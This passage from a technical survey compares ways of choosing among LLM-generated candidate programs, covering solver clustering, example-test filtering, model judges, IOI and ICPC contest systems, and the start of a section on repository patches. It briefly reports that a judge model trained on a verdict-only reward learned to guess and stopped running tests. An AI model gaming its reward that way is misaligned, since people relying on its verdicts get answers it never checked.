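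After filtering with the example tests, the selector compares the remaining candidates, one at a time, with a single representative of each existing group, starting with the largest. If the solver finds no difference within 15 seconds, the candidate joins that group. A candidate that differs from every representative starts a new group. At the end, the selector returns the representative of the largest group.

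One task was to find the greatest product of one or more numbers from a list. All ten candidates passed the example tests. For the list [0, 0, −1], the solver showed that one candidate returned 0 and another returned 1, which is impossible with those numbers. Similar searches separated two more candidates from the rest. The remaining seven formed the largest group, and all were correct.

Cho and colleagues tested seven models with ten candidates per problem. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with the tests that Liu and colleagues added. The averages are:

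| Problems | One program | CodeT | Solver, no example tests | Solver after example tests | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 61.1% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

The full method beat CodeT by more than three points on both sets, but CodeT did not filter with the example tests. Without that filter, the solver was slightly less accurate than CodeT, so the advantage appears to come from the example tests. Cho and colleagues did not report results for the filter alone. The solver nearly matched CodeT without using generated tests, which took the models an average of over 11 hours to write for LiveCodeBench.

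Giving the solver the limits on valid inputs raised the accuracy of its comparisons from 72.1% to 86.6% for pairs with at least one correct program. But the accuracy of the selected programs barely changed, from 64.6% to 64.7%. Even if the solver wrongly separates several correct programs from their cluster, that cluster can still be the largest.

The opposite problem occurs when the selector misses a real difference and groups a wrong program with correct ones. Cho and colleagues looked at 8,969 pools that each contained at least two correct programs. In 5.6% of them, the largest group contained a correct program, but most of its programs were wrong or its representative was wrong.

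The solver took about 75 seconds of computation per LiveCodeBench problem for ten candidates, though running problems in parallel cut the elapsed time to about six seconds. Using 20 candidates roughly doubled the run time. The tool works only on Python functions with declared input types. Cho and colleagues had to exclude 611 of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems because the programs for those problems read raw text, the usual format in programming contests. DiffCodeGen can handle both formats.

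Both methods have trouble with tasks that have several right answers. If a task accepts any valid schedule, for example, two correct programs can print different schedules for the same input, and both methods count that as a disagreement. Programs that share a bug may then agree with each other more often than the correct programs do. S\* should have less trouble, since its judge can safely pick either of two correct programs, but Li, Cao and colleagues did not test this separately.

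## How much of the gap selection recovers on self-contained problems

On contest-style problems, measured selectors recover anywhere from almost none to about 90% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k, which is the gain a perfect selector would provide. In the most careful comparison, filtering with example tests recovered 69% of the gap and selecting with generated tests recovered 23%.

### Five candidates per task on LiveCodeBench

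Hu had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write a pool of five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and repeated this with three random seeds. Every selector chose from the same 2,888 pools, about 960 per seed.

The first program was correct in 2,089 pools (72.33%), and at least one of the five was correct in 2,428 (84.07%). A perfect selector could therefore have gained 339 pools, or 11.74 percentage points. Filtering with example tests gave a correct program in 2,324 pools, a gain of 235, or 69% of the possible gain.

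| Selector | Selected accuracy | Gain in points | Recovered share | Tasks rescued | Tasks spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | 80.47% | 8.14 | 69% | 235 | 0 |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.83% | 3.50 | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| Generated tests | 75.03% | 2.70 | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| Smaller judge from another family | 74.31% | 1.97 | 17% | 175 | 118 |

A judge here is a language model that reads the candidates and picks one. The second judge did worse, but it was also smaller, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a judge should come from the same family as the model that wrote the programs.

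The 95% confidence interval for the example tests runs from 7.0 to 9.4 points, or roughly 60% to 80% of the gap recovered. The range is 19% to 40% for the same-family judge and 17% to 29% for generated tests. Hu had predicted that generated tests would beat both judges. They beat the smaller judge, but their difference from the same-family judge was within the margin of error.

### Where the gain comes from

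Hu breaks a selector's gain into parts:

gain = P(R and D) · q − P(C and D) · h

- R means that the task is recoverable: the first program is wrong, but another in the pool is correct.
- C means that the first program is correct.
- D means that the selector has a usable signal, such as tests that run or a readable answer from the judge. The probability of D is the signal's coverage.
- q is the selector's quality, the share of recoverable tasks with a signal on which it picks a correct program.
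- h is its harm, the share of tasks with a signal and a correct first program on which it switches to a wrong one.

Without a signal, the selector returns the first program and nothing changes. It is simplest to fold these cases in and measure the two rates over all recoverable tasks and all tasks with a correct first program. The same-family judge then rescued 199 of 339 (58.7%) and spoiled 98 of 2,089 (4.69%), so its gain was

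0.1174 × 0.587 − 0.7233 × 0.0469 = 0.0689 − 0.0339 = 0.0350

A harm rate below 5% cancelled half of what the judge had rescued. There were 6.2 correct first programs for every recoverable task, so each percentage point of harm reduced the recovered share by 6.2 points. The smaller judge, with a harm rate of 5.65%, rescued 52% of the recoverable tasks but lost the equivalent of 35%.

Harm matters most when many first answers are correct and few of the wrong ones can be rescued. In Hu's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model usually gave the same answer all five times. Only 18 of 594 pools were recoverable, while 283 had a correct first answer. The judge rescued 5 and spoiled 15, for a recovered share of −56%. Easy programming tasks leave similarly few chances for rescue. On HumanEval+, the same Qwen model had between four and six recoverable tasks out of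 164 in each run.

Tests did almost no harm on LiveCodeBench. A correct program passes a correct example test, so a selector that keeps the first program to pass will never replace a correct first program with a wrong one. Generated tests did little harm because they often had no effect. They existed for 77% of tasks, but at least one candidate passed them on only 36%. On the rest, the selector fell back on the first program.

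That leaves about 41% of tasks on which tests existed and rejected all five candidates. Only 16% of the pools had no correct program, so the tests must often have rejected correct ones. On individual candidates, the generated tests agreed with the official result 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the example tests. Since about 72% of the programs were correct, calling every program correct would have agreed more often than the generated tests did. The generated tests still raised accuracy because the selector ignored them when they rejected every candidate.

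Hu calls the 69% for example tests an upper bound from a partial oracle, because the example tests may also be among the tests that decide the score. Where they overlap, the selector has already run part of the scoring suite. Hu checked for overlap on only 50 of the 1,055 problems. This filter is also unavailable to a person whose request comes without examples.

### Codex on APPS

An older result looks much better than 69%. The AlphaCode paper lists scores for the 12-billion-parameter Codex model on APPS, with one program submitted after filtering 1,000 candidates on the example tests:

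| APPS problems | pass@1 | Selected accuracy | pass@1,000 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% | 89% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% | 70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% | 94% |

On the introductory problems, filtering recovered (22.78 − 4.14) / (25.02 − 4.14) = 18.64 / 20.88, or 89%, of the gap. Taken at face value, this result means filtering had nearly solved selection by 2021.

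The scoring tests were too weak to support that conclusion. In the AlphaCode team's audit, 60% of the APPS programs that passed the tests were wrong. The audit covered a different model's programs, but the same tests could also have passed incorrect programs from Codex.

Weak scoring tests raise the recovered share as well as the scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates pass the example tests and five of those are correct, so a random survivor is correct 25% of the time. If the scoring tests also accept 12 of the 15 wrong survivors, the measured success rate becomes 85%. A perfect selector scores 100% either way, so the recovered share rises from about 25% to about 85% even though selection hasn't improved. If the scoring tests were no stricter than the example tests, every survivor would count as correct and filtering would appear perfect.

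This may be why the hardest problems in the table have the highest share. Codex almost never solved them on one try, and a wrong program that passes both sets of tests counts as a successful selection.

### Choosing among decompiled programs

A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code. Compilation discards some information, so a language model used as a decompiler has to guess what is missing, and its guesses vary between samples. Mächtle and colleagues generated 100 candidates per function with the model LLM4Decompile and compared 18 ways of choosing one.

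They used two benchmarks. HumanEval-Decompile consists of HumanEval tasks translated into C, and ExeBench of C functions from real projects on GitHub. The model received either assembly code or the rougher pseudo-code that Ghidra, a standard reverse-engineering tool, produces. The last three columns are recovered shares:

| Benchmark and input | Random choice | Perfect selection | Perplexity | Consensus | Execution-guided |
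|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Decompile, pseudo-code | 68.2% | 92.7% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| HumanEval-Decompile, assembly | 47.0% | 80.4% | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| ExeBench, pseudo-code | 69.5% | 86.8% | 5% | 17% | 97% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 75.7% | 35% | 18% | 98% |

The gaps range from 16.3 to 33.4 points. All the scores leave out functions for which none of the 100 candidates compiled. For ExeBench with assembly, this excludes 572 of the 1,000 functions. The random choice is also only among candidates that compiled, so it is a somewhat stronger baseline than ordinary pass@1.

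Perplexity measures how improbable a program's tokens are under the model, and the selector returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity. This method needs no tests and recovered between 5% and 35% of the gap. The similar rule in the original Codex experiments recovered about 17%. But in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026), which used eight candidates for each of 150 LiveCodeBench problems, choosing by probability did worse than choosing at random among the surviving programs. Choosing by the share of tests passed worked best, and mixing in a judge's score and measures of code structure made the result worse.

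The consensus selector recovered 14% to 18% of the gap. It compared the candidates' text and structure, not their outputs, so its results don't show how well clustering by behaviour would have worked. When voting on text included candidates that failed to compile, the winner on ExeBench with assembly was correct only 15% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a random choice among the programs that compiled.

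The execution-guided selector seems to solve the problem on ExeBench, using the hidden tests to choose among candidates. It runs the checks in each function's own test harness and picks the candidate that passes the most. A person analysing unknown malware would not have those tests.

Its poor results on HumanEval-Decompile are harder to explain. Mächtle and colleagues suggest that the signal is less discriminating there because the functions are simpler, but a program that passes every scoring check should rank first however simple the function is. The selector and the scorer may have recorded different results on that benchmark.

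For some tasks, the selector can legitimately use an exact check. In *QEncodeBench* (2026), models encode problems as small quantum circuits, which a simulator can test exhaustively. The selector therefore finds a correct candidate whenever there is one, and recovers 100% of the gap. Ordinary programs have far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

### How the share changes with the model and the pool

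Hu's experiment used one model and five candidates. Cho and colleagues ran seven models with 5, 10 and 20 candidates on 438 LiveCodeBench problems, so their results show how the share of the gap recovered changes with the number of candidates. Their method, "Solver", filters candidates with example tests and then searches for inputs on which the remaining programs give different outputs.

| Candidates | pass@1 | CodeT | Solver | pass@k | CodeT's share | Solver's share |
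|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.6% | 60.5% | 63.3% | 67.5% | 36% | 62% |
| 10 | 56.5% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.4% | 33% | 59% |
| 20 | 56.5% | 61.4% | 66.2% | 73.0% | 30% | 59% |

As the gap grew, the solver continued to recover roughly the same share of it, while the share recovered by CodeT, which relies on generated tests, slowly fell. CodeT's share is similar to Hu's 23% for generated tests and the 36% in the study of industrial controllers, even though the three systems use their tests differently.

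The averages combine models for which selection recovered very different shares of the gap. With ten candidates, Llama-3.1-8B went from 12.7% to 25.6% against a ceiling of 27.4%, recovering 88% of the gap. The share was 39% for gpt-oss-20b, which started at 82.6%, and 26% for Qwen3-14B.

Most of Llama's gain came from the example tests. Without them, the share of the gap it recovered fell to 35%. A weak model writes many programs that fail the examples, so the filter can remove most of its mistakes. A stronger model's mistakes are more likely to pass the examples, so the selector has to rely on subtler differences between programs. Results from small models may therefore make example tests look more effective than they would be with a stronger model.

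Results from model judges vary just as much. Cho and colleagues also asked each model to pick the best of its own ten candidates. Their choices recovered 3% of the gap on average, compared with 30% for Hu's same-family judge. Cho and colleagues' models had between 4 and 20 billion parameters and were mostly weaker than the one Hu used.

Larger pools also take more computation to check. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), models wrote both programs and test suites over repeated rounds. Accuracy was often still rising after ten rounds. But every program had to run on every suite, so ten times as many rounds required a hundred times as many runs, and selection began to take more computation than generation.

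### Judges that run the program

The judges in Hu's comparison only chose between programs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter that takes a problem and one candidate program, then writes and runs its own tests before deciding whether to accept the program. If it rejects the program, it usually has to supply code that generates an input on which the program fails.

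Arbiter started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that wrote the programs in Hu's experiment. During training, correctly rejecting a program earned a reward of 0.05 by itself, while finding a valid input that made the program fail earned 0.75. When Deng and colleagues tried rewarding the verdict alone, the model learned to guess. Its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and its accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%.

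To select a program, the system runs Arbiter once or eight times on every candidate and picks at random among those accepted most often. Deng and colleagues compared this with results from *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, in which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs on which two candidates behave differently. For each input, their system gives a vote to every program in the largest group with matching outputs, and it selects the program with the most votes.

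These are the recovered shares for programs written by Qwen3-235B. The reward model scores a program's text without running it.

| Selector | LiveCodeBench, 8 candidates | LiveCodeBench, 64 | OJBench, 8 | OJBench, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9% | 1% | 3% | −9% |
| CodeT | 31% | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Voting on inputs from Ma and colleagues' model | 52% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Arbiter, one call | 77% | 73% | 70% | 65% |
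| Arbiter, eight calls | 84% | 82% | 79% | 76% |

The shares in the first three rows are approximate. Ma and colleagues did not report pass@k, so these shares use the ceilings that Deng and colleagues measured on new pools from the same model. The old and new pools had close pass@1 scores, but their ceilings may differ a little. The LiveCodeBench set has only 175 problems, and the gap with eight candidates is about 23 problems, so one problem moves the share by about four points.

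Arbiter's lead is far larger than that. Its accuracy rose with larger pools in every case, but here the ceiling rose faster, so its share fell slightly. When a smaller Qwen model wrote the programs, the share on LiveCodeBench rose instead, from 71% to 82% with one call per candidate and from 89% to 92% with eight.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from training and how much from extra computation. In their main tests, Deng and colleagues let Arbiter generate roughly 35,000 to 47,000 tokens per program and did not give the other selectors the same budget. They estimate that this output costs $0.0045 per call. At that price, eight calls on each of 64 candidates would cost about $2.30 per problem, and one call on each of eight candidates about four cents. Arbiter is also given the problem statement, so it can run the example tests, which pure voting on new inputs does not use.

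Deng and colleagues tested two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as judges of single programs but not as selectors. On programs for the harder problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 90.8% of the time without running any code, compared with 84.5% for Arbiter and 82.4% for Opus 4.8.

GPT-5.5's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 80% of the correct programs and 4% of the wrong ones. In a pool where one program in ten is correct, about 70% of the programs it accepted would be correct, compared with 10% of programs picked at random. This estimate assumes that it judges the programs in such a pool as accurately as those in the test. At $0.29 per check, judging 64 candidates would cost about $19.

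A formal proof checker can also be used to select programs, but a program can pass it without being shown to solve the problem. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 92% of the programs, but nearly nine in ten of those stated no property that their output had to satisfy. For these, the verifier checked matters such as termination, not whether the program solved the problem. Its acceptance would therefore have given a selector little basis for choosing between candidates.

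### The results in one table

The scores for the APPS row come from the AlphaCode paper. LCB is LiveCodeBench, and HE-D is HumanEval-Decompile.

| Study | Model | k | pass@1 | Selected accuracy | pass@k | Recovered share | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, LCB | Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 69% | Example tests |
| Hu, LCB | Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 72.3% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 30% | Same-family judge |
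| Hu, LCB | Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 72.3% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 23% | Generated tests |
| Hu, LCB | Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 72.3% | 74.3% | 84.1% | 17% | Smaller judge from another family |
| Cho and colleagues, LCB | Average of seven | 10 | 56.5% | 64.7% | 70.4% | 59% | Example tests and solver |
| Cho and colleagues, LCB | Average of seven | 10 | 56.5% | 61.1% | 70.4% | 33% | Generated tests and agreement |
| Ma and colleagues, LCB | Qwen3-235B | 64 | 74.7% | 82.9% | about 92.6% | about 46% | Voting on targeted inputs |
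| Deng and colleagues, LCB | Qwen3-235B | 64 | 74.7% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 82% | Trained judge that runs code |
| Deng and colleagues, OJBench | Qwen3-235B | 64 | 37.1% | 56.1% | 62.1% | 76% | Trained judge that runs code |
| AlphaCode paper, APPS introductory | Codex 12B | 1,000 | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 89% | Example tests, weak scoring tests |
| Mächtle and colleagues, HE-D, pseudo-code | LLM4Decompile 9B | 100 | 68.2% | 73.3% | 92.7% | 21% | Perplexity |
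| Mächtle and colleagues, ExeBench, pseudo-code | LLM4Decompile 9B | 100 | 69.5% | 70.4% | 86.8% | 5% | Perplexity |
| Mächtle and colleagues, ExeBench, pseudo-code | LLM4Decompile 9B | 100 | 69.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 97% | The scoring tests themselves |

The four rows from Hu are directly comparable with each other because each selector chose from the same pools of programs. The same is true of the two rows from Cho and colleagues and the two for ExeBench. The LiveCodeBench rows from Ma and colleagues and from Deng and colleagues are only roughly comparable, because the selectors chose from separate pools, though the same model generated the programs.

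Comparisons between the other studies are much weaker, even among those that used LiveCodeBench. Hu used about 960 problems, Cho and colleagues used 438 that ask for a single function, and Ma and colleagues used 175 recent ones. The number of candidates also differs, and a larger pool raises the ceiling. The 89% on APPS and the 97% on ExeBench do not belong in a ranking of selectors, because the APPS result depends on weak scoring tests and the ExeBench result depends on letting the selector use the scoring tests.

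## Programming contests after AlphaCode

AlphaCode's models wrote programs directly. Newer reasoning models first work through the problem in text, often for tens of thousands of tokens, so each sample takes far more compute but is much more likely to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a Codeforces rating of 808, while o1, the company's first large reasoning model, reached 1673.

Many of the best-documented contest systems since AlphaCode have used problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, and each problem has several subtasks, such as a version with smaller inputs. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The contest's grading software runs each submission on hidden tests and returns a score for every subtask. The final result counts the best score on each subtask, so a wrong submission uses up one of the 50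 tries but doesn't lower the score.

### OpenAI's hand-built scheme for 2024

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, which competed in IOI 2024. The system worked as follows:

1. It gave the model a separate problem statement for each subtask and sampled 10,000 programs per subtask.
2. The model wrote programs that generate random inputs, and validators, which are programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept 256 inputs, each accepted by at least 75% of the validators.
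3. It ran the candidates on these inputs and clustered those whose outputs all matched.
4. It scored each candidate with a trained scoring model and took off points for errors on the generated inputs and failures on the example tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from it.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest, up to 50 submissions per problem.

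The team set the weights in step 4 by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads.

The system also used the judge's verdicts. When a program solved a subtask, the system stopped submitting programs for that subtask and treated the program's outputs as correct. If a harder subtask included the solved one, the system discarded any candidate for the harder subtask that gave different outputs on the easier subtask's inputs. This gave the system expected outputs that were almost certainly right, which generated tests normally lack.

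| Model and selection, IOI 2024 | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full scheme | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, most computation per sample | 50 | 395.64 |

The scheme gained 57 points over random choice, about 28% of the 206-point gap between random choice and 10,000 submissions. A gold medal required about 360 points, so the model had written enough good programs for gold, but with 50 submissions the system finished in the 49th percentile.

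Most of the scheme's gain on Codeforces came from its simplest part, filtering out programs that failed the example tests. The model's rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 with filtering, and 2214 with the full scheme, so filtering accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained.

The last row of the table shows a later model, o3, which OpenAI tested on the same olympiad problems after the contest. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the full statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate, without using clustering or a scoring model. On Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2724, about 500 points above the full o1-ioi system.

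o3 succeeded partly because it had learned to check its own work. It would write a slow, simple program alongside a fast one and compare their outputs before answering. In February 2025, OpenAI concluded that such checking had made the hand-built scheme unnecessary. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a stronger model with a crude selector beat a weaker model with an elaborate one. OpenAI did not report what the scheme would have added to o3, which still had about a thousand samples and 50 submissions per problem.

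### An open-weight system with 5,000 candidates per subtask

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, built a similar system, GenCluster, around gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They tested it on the 39 subtasks of IOI 2025, sampling up to 5,000 C++ programs for each, or 195,000 in all.

For every subtask, the model wrote 100 input generators and 100 validators. GenCluster kept an input if at least 75 validators accepted it, and stopped when it had 100 inputs. The vote protects against mistakes in individual validators. For example, GenCluster still keeps a valid input if 10 of the 100 wrongly reject it.

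GenCluster then ran each compiled program on the 100 inputs. It computed a hash of each program's outputs, a short code that is identical for identical outputs, and grouped programs with matching hashes into clusters. Comparing hashes is much faster than comparing the full outputs of thousands of programs. GenCluster dropped any cluster whose programs crashed or printed nothing on even one input.

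A tournament ranked the clusters by number of wins. Each cluster's representative was its program with the longest reasoning, which played ten matches against representatives of randomly chosen clusters. In each match, gpt-oss-120b read both programs and picked the better one. The programs appeared in random order because a model judge may favour one position.

For each problem, GenCluster first submitted programs for the last subtask, usually the hardest. It took one program from each cluster in ranked order, then returned to the top cluster for another. When a program earned full marks on a subtask, GenCluster moved on to the next subtask.

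These are the scores with 5,000 candidates per subtask and 50 submissions per problem:

| How the system chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random choice, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
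| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Ranking by cluster size did no better than random choice, as expected on subtasks where correct programs are rarer than programs that share a mistake. The model's comparisons worked far better than either kind of vote.

Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning was worse than choosing at random, but using length to pick each cluster's representative added 40 points. A year earlier, o3 had scored high enough for gold using a similar rule from OpenAI, though probably more because of the programs it generated than because of the rule.

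GenCluster scored 332.27 with 50 candidates per subtask. With 5,000, it scored 114 points more, which put it 8 points above the gold threshold of 438.3. The higher score comes from a single run, so another run could have fallen short of gold.

With unlimited submissions, the best programs in the pool would have scored only slightly more than GenCluster at 50 candidates per subtask, but much more at 5,000. The tournament ranked the cluster containing the best program in the top 50 on 35 of the 39 subtasks, but that program might still not be submitted, because each problem allowed only 50 submissions. Problems averaged 6.5 subtasks, so an even split would allow fewer than eight submissions per subtask.

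Running more tests would not necessarily fix this. As Samadi and colleagues increased the number of generated inputs, the clusters became purer but also smaller and more numerous, which left more of them to rank. Playing more than ten matches per cluster barely helped either. The tournament already used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing all the programs.

### Revising programs after the judge's verdict

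GenCluster generated its candidates independently and used the judge's scores only to choose which to submit next. Other Nvidia systems also used the scores to write new programs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote 20 candidates in each of up to 50 rounds and scored 343.37 on IOI 2025, enough for a silver medal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) doubled the number of candidates per round and put earlier submissions and the judge's verdicts in the prompt.

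Ficek and colleagues developed this approach further in GenCorrect, published in September 2026. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem.
2. The system drops those that do not compile, groups the rest by the similarity of their code, and picks ten from different groups.
3. It submits the ten and receives their subtask scores.
4. It adds the best score so far on each subtask to the next prompt, with a few of the earlier programs. The prompt tells the model to choose one subtask with points still available and write a new program for it.

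Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. The crude selector in step 2 checks that a program compiles and looks complete, but doesn't run it on any test.

The IOI 2025 scores make it possible to separate some of the effects. The smaller model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and the larger one uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
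| One program per problem | 291 | 304 |
| First round, 10 submissions from 200 programs | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| Five rounds, 50 submissions from 1,000 programs | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Best of 200 programs, without revision | 461 | 505 |

The smaller model had scored 130 before its contest training, which added 161 points. The first round added about 70 more, and the other four rounds added about 108.

The first round has no feedback, so its 70 points are the part of the score due to sampling and selection. That figure still overstates the selector's contribution. Only the best result on each subtask counts, so ten random programs would also score more than one.

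Revision accounts for at most the 108 points gained in the later rounds. Those rounds also added 800 programs and 40 submissions, and Ficek and colleagues did not run the same rounds without feedback. The smaller model's final score is slightly above its best-of-200 score, but this does not prove that revision helped, because the best of 1,000 unrevised programs might have scored as much.

Some indirect evidence supports revision. With a crude selector and 50 submissions, both models roughly matched what a perfect selector would get from 200 independent programs. The gains were smaller on problems from the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the judge only accepts or rejects a program. The smaller model went from solving 8.6 of the 12 problems to 9.4, and the larger from 9.0 to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that an accept-or-reject answer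 gives the model less information than subtask scores do, but the unsolved problems may instead have been too hard.

GenCorrect scored higher than GenCluster while using 6,000 programs for the whole olympiad, about 3% of GenCluster's 195,000. The models account for some of this, since gpt-oss-120b scored about 244 points with one program per problem.

### The 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues ran a version of the larger system during IOI 2026 in August, before the organizers released the problems publicly. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the winning contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system had the same time limit as the contestants, the same 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. It also had up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips. The result is unofficial,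 and the IOI did not supervise the run.

The team gave up some quality in each sample to get more samples. They stored the model's parameters at lower precision and made other changes that let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. On the 2025 problems, this cut its score with one program from 59.4% of the points to 52.8%.

They also increased the last round from 200 programs to 1,000 and chose among them by execution. The model wrote input generators, validators and a script for scoring the outputs, and the system submitted the ten highest-scoring programs. These changes probably made little difference. In five runs after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, which includes the live score. At least one of the five runs would have finished just behind the human winner.

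### OpenAI's later contest systems

OpenAI has published much less about its systems since o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) describes OpenAI's IOI 2025 entry as several general-purpose reasoning models with light software around them. Another model and a basic heuristic chose the submissions. The system scored 533.29, behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

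At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model selected which to submit. For 11 problems, the first submission was correct. The hardest problem took nine submissions.

The 11 correct first submissions were made without feedback from the judge, so they are better evidence of accurate selection than an olympiad score based on 50 tries. But OpenAI did not say how many candidates the models wrote or how many of them were correct. If nearly all were correct, choosing one at random would have worked almost as well.

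In July 2026, OpenAI entered an exhibition match against 12 of the world's best competitive programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model won both divisions, one for exact algorithms and one for open-ended optimization. In the seven-hour algorithm contest, the model solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E.

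The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the few known details of the system. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said it was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a "small harness" to scale up computation at test time. It had no internet access. After two hours, it had failed several attempts at problems D and E, the two hardest. It solved D after about three hours and E later.

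A harness of this kind could sample many programs in parallel, revise them after each rejection, or do both. OpenAI has not said which of these its system did or how many programs it wrote, so selection's contribution to the win can't be separated from that of the rest of the system.

### The judge as a verifier

For the purposes of the contest, a judge makes no mistakes, because its verdicts decide the score. Systems can also consult it cheaply.

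| Contest | Answer to each submission | Cost of a wrong submission |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Score on each subtask | One of 50 tries |
| ICPC World Finals | Accepted or rejected | 20 minutes' penalty if the team later solves the problem |
| AtCoder algorithm final | Verdict during the contest | 5 minutes' penalty |

Penalties at the ICPC and AtCoder only break ties between competitors with the same number of solved problems or points. OpenAI was 4,000 points ahead, so under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), its failed attempts at problems D and E could not have dropped it from first place. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the optimization division had no penalty for resubmitting, but competitors had to wait at least five minutes between submissions.

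Selection is much easier when a contest allows many submissions. If 5% of the programs that pass the example tests are correct, choosing among them at random succeeds 5% of the time with one submission and about 92% of the time with 50. The selector is equally bad in both cases, but only one of the 50 submissions has to be correct.

Outside a contest, a user usually has no such judge. The system has to return one program, with no verdict to show whether it is correct or to guide a revision. The scores that GenCluster, GenCorrect and o1-ioi achieved with 50 submissions are therefore a poor guide to how well they would do with one.

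Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) gives more direct evidence, since models have no judge to score their programs during the attempt. Each model works alone as a coding agent on the 18 problems from three olympiads. It has a compiler, the problem statement and the sample files, and it can write and run its own tests. Only its final program counts.

In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on that year's olympiad problems. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 49%. The two top models could not have memorized the solutions, because the problems came out after the developers had trained the models. An outside selector could not improve these two models' scores on the problems.

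GPT-6 Astra used about 960,000 tokens per problem. GenCluster had used about 2.4 billion per problem on IOI 2025, including the tournament, to earn 74% of the points. Most of the reduction must come from the stronger model, but the agent may still use some of the old method within its session, where it can draft several programs and run them against each other. Contest problems suit this kind of checking because the statement defines the correct output for every valid input. An agent can therefore write a slow program that is easy to get right and use it to test a fast one.

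## Choosing among patches to real repositories

Unlike a contest statement, a bug report usually describes just one thing that went wrong, and whoever fixes the bug has to work out what the software should do in related cases. This makes choosing among attempted fixes harder than choosing among contest programs. Each attempt also takes far more computation to generate.

Here, each candidate is a *patch*, a set of edits to the files of an existing software project. The patch comes from a coding agent, a language model that searches the project's files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of steps. The full record of these steps is the agent's *trajectory*. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSWE-Preview, an open-weight agent model, used about 850,000 tokens for 16 attempts at one task, or about 53,000 per patch. Because each patch takes so many tokens, experiments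 usually have between 5 and 32 patches per task instead of thousands.

Agents also tend to test their own patches before submitting them, so the mistakes that remain are often ones their tests missed. A selector that writes similar tests is likely to miss many of these mistakes too.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

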